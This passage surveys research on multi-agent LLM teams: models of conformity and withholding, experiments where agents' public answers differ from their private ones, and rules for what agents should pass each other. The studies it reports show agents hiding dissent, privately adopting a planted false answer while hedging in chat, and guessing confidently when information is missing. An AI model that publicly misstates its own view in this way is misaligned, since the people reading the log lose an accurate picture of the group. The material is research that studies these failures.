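The group gains right answers when a wrong agent sees a right one. An agent with $q$ visible peers has a chance of about $qY_t$ of seeing a single right answer among them. That answer makes up $1/q$ of what it sees, so it reconsiders with probability $\rho/q$ and then reaches the right answer with probability $r$. The $q$ cancels out, which leaves a gain of $\rho r Y_t$. The agents that are publicly right are the ones that were privately right and spoke up:

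$$Z_{t+1} = T Z_t + \rho r Y_t, \qquad Y_{t+1} = (1-c) Z_t$$

If we ignore the one-round delay and put $(1-c)Z_t$ in place of $Y_t$, the share of right agents changes each round by the factor

$$\Lambda = T + (1-c)\rho r = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1)$$

The net correction rate $\gamma$ is the rate at which reconsideration turns wrong answers into right ones, $\rho r$, minus the rate at which it does the reverse, $\rho(1-r)$. The correct minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that correction by agents that speak up, $(1-c)\gamma$, outweighs the loss from agents that withhold and then convert, $ca$. The two balance at the critical withholding rate:

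$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

If $\rho = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, then $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c^* = 0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. The correct minority grows when agents withhold 40% of the time ($\Lambda = 1.16$) and shrinks when they withhold 70% of the time ($\Lambda = 0.83$). Including the delay brings the long-run factors closer to 1, at about 1.11 and 0.87, so the minority grows or shrinks more slowly, but the threshold $c^*$ stays the same.

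In this model, withholding alone doesn't keep a group on the wrong answer. If agents never internalise what they state ($a = 0$) and reconsidering helps on balance, $c^*$ is 1, so the correct minority can grow at any withholding rate below 1. If reconsidering is no better than guessing ($r$ at most 0.5), the group can't recover even when every agent speaks up. The threshold also disappears when each agent sees only one peer, because one correct answer is then a majority of what the agent sees. As long as $\gamma$ is positive, a group that has settled on the right answer stays there however much its members withhold.

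### Testing the model on a hiring panel

Mansuri and colleagues tested these predictions on nine language models, using an invented hiring decision. Five agents had to choose between two candidates by counting positive findings. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had private notes with one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so they counted four against three and chose wrongly. Up to three "informed" agents had four private findings for the stronger candidate instead of two, which was enough for each of them to choose correctly alone.

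In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. The researchers also asked the agent for its private answer. They measured the gain from discussion, which is how much more often the most common answer was correct after discussion than before.

The instructions to agents also varied. One version asked for honesty and told agents, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." A second added nothing. A third told agents that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them partly on cohesion. Agents withheld more as the pressure to agree increased. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain from discussion fell as the estimated withholding rate rose relative to each combination's $c^*$.

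The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench, another set of hidden-profile tasks, and on a set of medical diagnoses. It was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require several documents. The model also predicted too few recoveries from a wrong majority. In the logs, groups recovered when private findings reached the shared evidence, but the equations include only answers, not facts.

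To test whether withholding causes the loss, the researchers controlled the public answers of four of the language models. When the program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When the program instead published every private answer, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so publishing the private answers revealed little new disagreement.

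That result affects how to read the withholding rate, which counts rounds where an agent's previous private answer opposed the majority but its new public answer agrees with the majority. An agent persuaded by the evidence also meets this definition. In the models that reason before answering, the private answer had usually changed along with the public one, often when the shared evidence also favoured the majority. Most of the "withholding" counted for these models was therefore a change of answer rather than hidden disagreement.

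Discussion helped more in all six models where the researchers switched reasoning off or down to the lowest available setting. Withholding didn't change consistently, but agents with reasoning on were generally at least as likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and their net correction rate was lower. They also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice and keep back those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini was worse at using decisive evidence once it was shared, but its teams shared it more often and gained more from discussion. This doesn't show that reasoning is bad for teams in general, because the task involved counting findings in a fixed format and agents couldn't argue about why a finding mattered.

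### When agents adopt a false answer and don't voice it

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in *Believed but Not Said*. They had ten agents discuss one factual question in a group chat for 16 rounds, with none, one or three of the agents instructed to keep arguing for a plausible false answer. After each round, they asked each of the remaining agents for its private answer. The questions came from three collections of facts and were filtered so that the models almost never gave the false answer unprompted.

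When no agent argued for the false answer, 0.6% of the ordinary agents privately gave it at the end. This rose to 44.8% with one advocate and 60.5% with three. With three advocates, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns that followed some exposure to it, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7% of them.

Most of the agents that had privately switched to the false answer either ignored the false claim in their messages or hedged. In one chat about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, an agent privately gave the false answer, Orchies, both before and after its turn, but in its message it only wondered why so many sources gave Amsterdam. The timing of the private question doesn't explain the mismatch between private answers and messages, because even among agents that gave the false answer both before and after the round, 57.6% of messages hedged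 on the claim or ignored it. However, a language model labelled the messages, and Huang and colleagues note that it may have missed implicit endorsements.

Agents that kept the right answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. An ordinary agent that had not yet adopted the false answer did so in 9% of rounds when no other ordinary agent had, and in 66% when at least five had. About 80% of the switches happened by round 4. Being in a larger group gave little protection. On a sample of the same questions, a lone agent facing one advocate of the false answer ended up with it 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for agents in the group of ten, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

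The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one finds hidden dissent and the other finds hidden agreement:

| | Mansuri and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong answer | usually most of the group | one or three agents out of ten |
| Public message | must name a candidate | free chat |
| Basis for an answer | written findings split among agents | the model's own knowledge and the chat |
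| Mismatch | private dissent, public agreement, mainly in GPT-4o-mini | private adoption, public hedging or silence |

Huang and colleagues point to a difference found in research on people. Majorities mostly produce public agreement without private change, while persistent minorities shift private judgments more than public behaviour. When three of an agent's nine peers advocate an answer, the agent hears it but is under less pressure to announce it than if a majority advocated it.

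The message format must also matter. On the hiring panel, an agent with a private answer has to state either that answer or the other one, whereas in a chat it can ask a question or change the subject. Huang and colleagues reply that free chat can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the right answer rejected the false claim far more often than agents with the false answer endorsed it (61.9% against 34.3%). This is a fair point, but rejecting a claim and endorsing one are different acts, and a polite chatbot may do one more readily than the other. An experiment that varied both the size of the majority and the message format could settle this.

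The findings are also more similar than they first appear. In most of the models that Mansuri and colleagues tested, the private answer followed the majority, which is the internalisation in their equations. Both experiments therefore suggest that changed private answers are often a bigger problem than dishonest public ones. To someone reading the log, hidden dissent makes a group look more united than it is, while hidden adoption makes it look healthier than it is.

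### Wrong guesses about what the others think

An agent may also go along with a majority that doesn't exist. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses 480 workplace decisions, each with three options: proceed, block, or send for review. In one, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer with an unusual route and a vague explanation, and the right choice is to send it for review. Four agents first decided alone. Each then received comments, supposedly from peers, that hinted at a wrong option without stating a vote. Each agent then gave a public decision and guessed what the others had privately decided.

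All nine models became less accurate after the comments. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 77.6% to 61.2%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47.3% of scenarios with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least three of the four agents answered correctly alone, but at most one did after the comments. Neutral comments lowered the same model's accuracy far less, to 72.8%.

The agents were also bad at guessing their peers' private decisions. Depending on the model, 56 to 77% of guesses differed from what most of the other three had decided. When the researchers revealed the recorded private decisions, most models returned to roughly their original accuracy, and Qwen-2.5-7B recovered to 77.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped a little further.

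The results don't establish that agents' wrong guesses about their peers caused their wrong decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash guessed worst but lost much less accuracy than Qwen-2.5-7B, which guessed best. The revealed decisions were mostly right, so they also helped agents find the right option, whatever they had thought about their peers. The researchers didn't ask for a second private answer after the comments, so an agent that changed its public decision may have been persuaded rather than merely going along.

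Sheshanarayana and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite these doubts. They recommend keeping the agents' first private judgments and exposing disagreement. This takes little extra work when agents already answer alone before a discussion. In the case of the smudged label, the program would record the fourth agent's 8 before that agent received the three reports of a 6.

### Is a private answer a belief?

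The main objection to all this work is that a private answer is just another output. Telling a model that nobody will see its reply doesn't reveal its internal reasoning, and the reply may simply summarise the discussion.

Mansuri and colleagues largely accept this. They define "belief" as the answer to their private question and make no claim about what a model really believes. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues likewise treat the confidential reply as a second output to compare with the first. Such comparisons are enough to show that a change of audience changes the answer, but the measurements still depend on how researchers ask. When Mansuri and colleagues requested the private and public answers in a single reply, the private answer had generally not yet moved to the majority's, so some rounds that had counted as internalisation now counted as withholding without internalisation.

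Huang and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest alternatives. Their original question told agents to use both their knowledge and the discussion, which could have invited a summary. So they went back to a sample of saved chats with three advocates and asked the same agents different questions about the final round:

| Question | Agents giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| Original private question | 58.8% |
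| The answer you yourself believe | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages made anonymous | 53.9% |
| The answer the group settled on | 61.5% |

Agents kept 86.4% of their false answers when asked for their own view. Hiding which messages were theirs made almost no difference, so they weren't just staying consistent with what they had written. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the right one as its own, so the models can evidently distinguish the two questions. These results show that the false answer is stable across several ways of asking, which makes it likely to affect what the agent does next, though they don't prove that the agent has beliefs.

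*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) infers a hidden quantity from how an agent's stated probabilities change, without asking for a private answer. Three agents in a ring diagnosed diseases from symptoms, and each saw one neighbour's previous answer. Some probabilities moved outside the range of the agents' starting opinions. Standard models of opinion change don't allow this, because in them an agent moves only towards its neighbours' opinions or back to its own starting point. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of Covid rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above where any of the agents had started.

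Pokharel and Dantu therefore add an anchor $b_i$, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling agent $i$ whatever its neighbour says. With $x_i$ as the agent's current opinion and $x_j$ as its neighbour's, the next opinion is

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha\big(x_i(k)-x_j(k)\big) - \beta_i\big(x_i(k)-b_i\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the neighbour's pull and $\beta_i$ the strength of the anchor's. If both agents start at 0.60, the neighbour exerts no pull. With an anchor at 0.95 and $\beta_i = 0.34$, about the average in the experiments, the agent still moves to $0.60 + 0.34 \times 0.35$, or about 0.72.

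A model with extra hidden quantities will nearly always fit old data better, so the researchers tested theirs on runs they hadn't used for fitting. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 44% of the variation in the opinion changes, against about 5% for the standard models. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better on average than the standard models, and for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than always predicting the average change. Pokharel and Dantu say they haven't shown that the anchor is a belief. It could also be a habit of growing more confident when asked again, since they don't compare these runs with agents that reconsidered alone. An anchor can also be wrong, and Llama, which had the clearest anchors, had the lowest accuracy, at 43%.

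*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside the models. It used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", where a model has to identify Spain to answer Madrid. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Just as the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou translated its internal numbers into the words it was close to producing and checked whether "Spain" ranked among the top 100.

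In three of four models, agents that gave in to the majority still represented the middle step of their original answer clearly more often than an unrelated step. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, and 22 and 24 points for the other two. It was only 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer from it. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the internal signal for the original middle step sometimes restored the original answer.

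Ni and Zou call this "a represented premise, not a belief". A model may work out that the church is in Spain only because the question mentions the church. The method can't show that an agent has been persuaded either, because the signal was also weak in agents that had only been told what to say. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on the answers the hidden signals favoured was no more accurate in the first round than a vote based on the stated answers.

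For someone building a team of agents, the most useful result may be a side finding that hiding an agent's earlier answer can change how often it gives in to its peers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite effect, giving in on 90% when its answer was visible and 71% when it was hidden. Ni and Zou didn't test compaction, but a summary that leaves out an agent's earlier answer removes the same text from its context.

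## What a message between agents must contain

The order agent in the purchasing team gave an accurate report but left out the supplier's free-replacement term, even though it had no disagreement to withhold. The sharing rule partly determines whether such a fact reaches the orchestrator.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common rules for sharing context between agents: pass the full history, pass a summary, or search the history for relevant excerpts. An agent can also send only its conclusion and a confidence level, or send nothing until another agent asks.

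| Rule | What the delivery agent might send | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | the photograph and all its reasoning about the digit | long and expensive to read |
| Pass a summary | "20 connectors arrived, apparently six-pin" | may drop the detail that matters |
| Pass retrieved excerpts | the passages closest in meaning to the orchestrator's task | the search can miss a relevant passage |
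| Pass a conclusion with a confidence | "Six-pin, 80%" | hides the evidence behind the number |
| Answer only when asked | a reply to "Is the label legible?" | nobody may think of the question |

### Three requirements

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three things that have to go right before a message can help:

- **Sufficiency:** the format of the message can carry the information that the joint decision needs.
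- **Selection:** the sender picks out the relevant facts and sends them.
- **Utilisation:** the recipient draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

The order agent's report failed on selection, because the agent could have mentioned the replacement term but didn't. If the program had let agents reply only with a number, the format would have been insufficient whatever the agent chose to include. If the orchestrator had received the term and still planned the purchase, the failure would have been in utilisation.

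A wrong final answer looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, Chu and Shen used artificial tasks for which they could calculate the correct probability exactly, and checked which facts had reached the final reader. They mainly tested two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with some checks on the smaller Gemma 4 E4B.

### Sufficiency and the reporting loss

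Suppose connectors come in two types, and the ordered and delivered types are each equally likely to be either, independently of each other. Whichever type the order agent finds on the purchase order, the chance that the delivery matches is 50%, so the agent accurately reports 50%. The delivery agent also reports 50%, for the same reason. The orchestrator learns nothing from these two reports, although it could determine whether the delivery matched the order if it had both connector types.

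Chu and Shen measure this kind of failure with logarithmic loss. A forecast that gave probability $p$ to what happened has a loss of $-\ln p$ nats. The loss is zero if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 100%, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, if it gave 50%.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the information that every agent has, $U$ all the private evidence, and $P^*$ the exact probabilities that the agents' separate evidence implies. The lowest average loss anyone can achieve with $S$ and some further information $Z$ is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid S, Z)$, which is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains. The reporting loss is the extra loss from receiving the probabilities instead of the evidence:

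$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*)$$

The last term, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the private evidence would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already had the shared information and every agent's exact probability. The equation holds because the probabilities follow from the evidence, so including them alongside the evidence adds no information.

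In the connector case, the probabilities leave an uncertainty of $\ln 2$, while the facts leave none. The reporting loss is therefore 0.69 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Better calibration wouldn't reduce this loss, because both reports are already perfectly calibrated.

Probabilities are enough when the agents' observations are independent once the true state is fixed. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor on a machine, and all three have the result of a shared inspection. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, the orchestrator can combine the agents' odds $O_1, \dots, O_n$ exactly:

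$$O = \frac{O_1 O_2 \cdots O_n}{O_S^{\,n-1}}$$

Here $O_S$ is the odds from the shared inspection alone. Every agent's odds already include the inspection, so multiplying them counts it $n$ times, and the division removes the extra copies. For example, suppose the inspection puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1, and three sensors, each 70% reliable, all indicate a fault. Each agent's odds are then $3 \times 7/3$, or 7 to 1 (87.5%), and the combined odds are $7^3/3^2$, or about 38 to 1 (97.4%). Averaging the three reports would give 87.5%, which is too low, and multiplying without the division would give 99.7%, which is too high. In Chu and Shen's version of this task, the formula recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings with both Qwen models.

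A harder version of the connector task added a capacity and an operating temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of the three models. When a program forwarded the specifications instead, a model reading them got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported the exact probabilities, so the 16 errors each made came from the format rather than from poor estimates. Answering "no" every time would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible under the task's rules.

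The reporting loss also predicted the size of the penalty for sending probabilities. Chu and Shen varied this loss across nine settings of another task, and the 27B model's measured penalty was always within 0.02 nats of the calculated one. The 9B model's own mistakes obscured the pattern.

### Selection and the value of asking first

Choosing what to include is harder when an agent has many facts and only one will matter. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that shows whether each error code means the machine needs service, and another agent has the code that came up.

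Suppose one agent has a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries, and another has a code identifying the entry it needs. If the first agent must send its message without knowing the code, the message needs on the order of 64 bits. There are $2^{64}$ possible manuals, so with fewer bits at least two of them would produce the same message, and the reader would be wrong about one of the two whenever the code identified an entry where they differ. Tolerating occasional errors lowers the number of bits, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the manual. If the second agent sends the code first, the code takes 6 bits, because $2^6 = 64$, and the answer takes 1. Compaction is like the first case, because an agent writes the summary before the later questions arrive.

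In the experiment, the agents could deliver at most 64 tokens in total and wrote entries in the form "E017=1". A 64-entry manual would have taken 460 tokens, so a program that sent entries in order could fit only seven. The program delivered the needed entry in 29 of 100 cases, and with some guessing the reader got 74 right. When the reader asked for what it needed first, it got all 100 right with both Qwen models. When everyone had the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from learning the question before answering it.

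When the models chose which entries to send, they sent fewer than would fit. The 9B model sent an average of 2.8 entries and included the needed one in only 10 cases, while the 27B model sent an average of 4.9 and included it in only 19.

The advantage of asking first disappeared when a program packed the manual into a compact code. The complete 64-entry manual and the question then took at most 33 tokens together, and the reader answered correctly every time. Any format must carry the manual's 64 bits, but 64 tokens can hold far more than that in an efficient format. Asking first should remain useful for ordinary prose, which nobody can pack this tightly.

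An agent also has to actually ask. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it scored 35 out of 50 when asking first, slightly below the 37 it scored without asking first. It answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry arrived. The 9B model also occasionally sent an empty question, and the reader then usually guessed with complete confidence instead of reporting that something was missing.

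Asking first takes three model calls, while sending a message without asking takes one. For the 27B model, this raised the total tokens processed per case from about 4,700 to 12,200, even though the messages were shorter. A team that measures only message length would miss this increase.

### Utilisation and the collaboration gap

Chu and Shen also encoded a manual of 1,024 entries in the compact code. The 27B model received the whole manual and the question, but with 4,096 tokens for reasoning it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same prompts and 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are few, but the messages were complete, so the model must have failed to use them.

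How a message presents its content also matters. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), two agents read documents before anyone had asked a question, and a third agent later answered one. When the third agent received the complete documents with labels showing which agent each came from, it gave exactly the right answer 23.8% of the time. The same small model scored 35.9% when it received all the raw documents together, and 56.0% when it received the senders' internal states instead of text.

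Agents can also misinterpret a correct fact. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze, with a different half of the squares hidden from each. The agents had to agree on every move. One pair, both running Grok-3, had trouble because one agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the other read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same under both conventions, so the mistake wasn't apparent early on.

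The collaboration gap is the drop in performance when a model that can solve a task alone has to solve it with a copy of itself. Nearly all of the 32 models in the study had one. To test whether dividing the map explained the whole drop, Davidson and colleagues also gave a single agent both half-maps. About a third of the models did significantly worse with these than with one complete map, but many more did worse in pairs.

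Differences in the opening message seem to explain some of the gap between models. OpenAI's o3 began by setting a coordinate system, stating where the path started and asking for the squares it was missing. GPT-4.1-mini, which could also solve mazes alone, explained its symbols but did not propose a coordinate system. When a stronger model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one took over, much of the gap closed. Agreeing on what the words mean is therefore worth some tokens, even though it conveys no facts about the maze.

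A team has other ways to lose, and some ways to gain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, built 180 tasks in which agents with different information plan a menu or divide up work. They compared the discussing agents with a single agent that received all the information and decided in one round. For the work-division tasks, they also ran discussions in which every agent had all the information. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward, without calculation tools:

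| Model | Menu, discussion | Menu, single agent | Work, discussion | Work, single agent | Work, discussion with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

On the work tasks, dividing the information lowered every model's score, from a loss of 5 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 34 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But fully informed agents that discussed the task beat the single agent every time, and for the two weakest models this gain was larger than the loss from dividing the information. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to chances to notice and correct errors. However, they had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the discussion may have supplied thinking that a single agent would normally do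 by itself.

### HiddenBench and facts that nobody mentions

In the lookup task, the agents know that one has the manual and the other has the code. Agents in a real team often don't know who has what. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark built around this problem. In its 65 hidden-profile tasks, agents aren't told in their prompts that their information differs.

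In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them have seven facts that make West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, look better than North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The right answer is North Hill. The river level is alarming only when combined with the dam, and the truck is alarming only when combined with the fire. As with the two connector types, an agent can't judge how much its own fact matters from that fact alone.

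Li and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Models that did well as single agents didn't reliably do well in groups.

To find the bottleneck, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In one version, every agent had to disclose all its facts in the first round. In another, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. They also tried a short procedure with two stages. In the exchange stage, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. In the decision stage, each agent stated the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

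| Version | GPT-4.1, % correct | Gemini-2.5-Flash, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Summary after each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Full disclosure in the first round | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The models could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in choosing which facts to share. Agents may sometimes have kept disagreement to themselves, but they also don't seem to consider that other agents may lack information they have. A summary helps less because it can only include what an agent has already mentioned.

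Full disclosure works well here partly because the tasks are small. The evacuation task has eleven facts, each a sentence long, whereas a working agent may have processed 40,000 tokens. The exchange procedure is more realistic for a team of such agents, and with GPT-4.1 it came fairly close to matching full disclosure.

Asking agents to be more open helped less. On three tasks with GPT-4.1, accuracy was 23.3% with ordinary discussion, 36.7% when agents were told that their information might differ, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything. Longer discussion didn't help, as accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. Larger groups gained less from discussion. The improvement was 35 percentage points for three agents and under 1 point for seven, although each group size had its own tasks, and most sizes had only five tasks.

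A program can decide which agent to ask for facts, instead of relying on agents to volunteer them. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller chooses the next move in a discussion from four options: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, seek new evidence, or bring in a quiet agent. For the first two, it calls on the agent whose stated probabilities differ most from the group average. For the other two, it calls on the agent that has spoken least. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy on hidden-profile tasks over fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes beat groups in which every agent had all the evidence.

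The controller uses a lot of compute because, before each turn, it tries the available moves on copies of the discussion and keeps only one. Babu and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee for its choices, but this covers a score built from signs such as disagreement and repetition, not whether the group's answer is right.

### Which facts to pass on

When there is too much to pass on, HiddenBench results can be a misleading guide to whether agents should favour facts that few of them have mentioned. The benchmark always gives the useful facts to single agents and the misleading ones to everybody, so any rule that favours rare facts will look good on it. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, where they compressed scripted discussions into short notes for a final decision-maker. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer 88.2% of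 the time from notes that kept the rarest facts first, compared with 51.3% from a written summary.

Imel and colleagues built 480 tasks in which useful, misleading and irrelevant facts could each be either shared or private. Averaged over these tasks, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing at random (64.0% and 64.5% with one model). Keeping the facts most relevant to the decision scored 72.6%, almost as high as passing on everything. But in the classic arrangement, where useful facts are private and misleading ones are shared, keeping the rarest facts beat even a perfect relevance filter by 23 to 31 points.

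Misleading facts are usually relevant. In one task, a supplier has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are true and relevant to the decision, and a note that keeps only one of them biases it. Imel and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the balance of evidence in the notes. Once they accounted for that balance, the rule that had produced the notes made little further difference.

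The decision-maker also gave more weight to facts labelled with several agents' names. The researchers had given all of those agents the same sentence, so the names did not reflect independent observations, which would have justified the extra weight. Removing the labels or assigning them at random raised accuracy in the classic arrangement by 13 to 24 points overall. A message should therefore make clear whether three agents checked something or one agent checked it and two repeated it.

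When agents discussed freely instead of following a script, the useful facts never came up. No rule for choosing facts did better than another, and a decision-maker with the full transcript did worse than one with no notes.

### Sending probabilities instead of proposals

A numerical confidence takes little space, so a rule that agents pass on only a conclusion and their confidence in it is attractive despite the connector case. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compare such messages with even shorter ones that contain only a proposed action.

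Their theoretical example uses clues $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Alice has the first and third clues and Bob has the second. The probability that "yes" is the right decision is

$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Suppose the clues are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. The full probability is then 0.45, so the agents should choose "no". Alice can't evaluate the terms that contain Bob's clue, but they average to zero, so she sends 0.70. Bob infers from this that $b_1$ is $+1$, adds his own clue and sends 0.55. Alice then infers that $b_2$ is $-1$, adds her third clue and gets 0.45.

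If Alice and Bob exchange only proposals, Alice starts with "yes". Bob would also answer "yes" whichever clue he had, because his probability of "yes" would be either 0.55 or 0.85. Alice therefore learns nothing from his reply and stays with "yes". The agents reach the wrong answer this way in a quarter of all cases, however long they continue.

This is consistent with the connector case. Without the term $0.20\,b_1$, Alice would start with 0.50 whatever her clue, just like the order agent. A probability passes on evidence only when different evidence leads to different probabilities, and Shi and colleagues chose the numbers in their example so that it always does.

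Real models don't report exact probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested four of them on a version of Davidson and colleagues' mazes. For GPT-5 and two GPT-5.4 models, sending stated probabilities worked no better than sending proposed moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked only slightly better. The researchers then trained a small network to calibrate the probabilities, so that moves given a 70% chance would be right about 70% of the time. The network also used the previous message, because an agent may lean towards the number it has just received. After four rounds, agents solved at least twice as many mazes with the calibrated messages as with the raw ones.

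Some of that gain has little to do with sharing uncertainty. Because of the maze layout, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. It did about as well as the network for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. The method also needs past cases with known answers, which a team working on a new kind of problem won't have.

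### Comparing the sharing rules directly

Agents often perform badly when they pass everything to each other, even though this leaves out no needed fact. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, pairs of agents that passed on their full responses solved almost no mazes, while GPT-5.4-nano working alone with the whole maze solved more than 85%.

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five rules for what agents pass to each other, using Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In some tasks, two agents each held part of the evidence for a question. In others, four agents saw the complete question and worked in a fixed order as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Passing the full output used many tokens and was rarely the best choice. Passing only the conclusion worked fairly well in the fixed order, where each agent knew from its role what to do with it, but much less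 well when the evidence was divided. Brief summaries gave erratic results. Passing only the piece of work, such as a plan or a retrieved fact, was often the most accurate rule for divided evidence, but the agents then missed the cues to stop and used about three times as many tokens.

Huang, Wu and Zhang propose messages with three fields: the action the sender took or wants next, the evidence behind it, and the result. On one set of questions whose evidence was divided among agents, those using these messages scored 69.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The score fell to 64.9 without the action, 65.2 without the evidence, and 64.3 with only the result. Sending only the result also used 13% more tokens than sending all three fields, since a short message can lead to a longer conversation.

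The timing of a message can matter too. In *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) passed on each step of an agent's reasoning as soon as it was complete, instead of waiting for the whole response. Across eight sets of maths, science and programming problems, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 by an average of 7.3 points and that of GPT-5.4 by 1.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to early steps tending to be more reliable, since an agent that receives them first has begun its own reasoning by the time the weaker ones arrive. Streaming beat sending the complete response by 24 points when they corrupted only the last steps, but lost by 36 when they corrupted only the first. The receiving agent also generates text after every step instead of once, so extra reasoning may explain part of the average gain.

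Agents that read the same documents tend to repeat each other, so it sometimes helps to divide the evidence among them. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose agents each read a different part of the available documents and then exchange their reasons. The team's average squared error was 0.165, compared with 0.182 when every agent read everything.

A rule can also make senders separate what they observed from what they inferred. *Proxifield* (2026) uses a prompt that allows one claim per bullet point. For a claim about the world, the agent must copy, word for word, the complete line of evidence that establishes it. If no single line does, the agent must leave the claim out. Plans and hypotheses go in separate bullets marked as reasoning. Under this rule, the delivery agent could not have reported "six-pin" as an observation, because the smudged label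 contained no line to copy. It could have offered "six-pin" as a hypothesis, which would have given the orchestrator a reason to check. The rule would not have kept the free-replacement term from being lost, because that term was legible but nobody had asked about it.

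## Rules that forbid sharing

A sharing rule can also forbid an agent to pass on facts that it may use in its own reasoning, or allow it to share them only with certain recipients. Suppose the user tells the purchasing team's orchestrator that the company will pay at most $150 for the connectors, and that suppliers must not learn this. The order agent corresponds with the supplier, so it is the agent most likely to reveal this limit. The reviewer is allowed to know the limit and needs it to check a $140 plan.

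### Leakage and over-withholding

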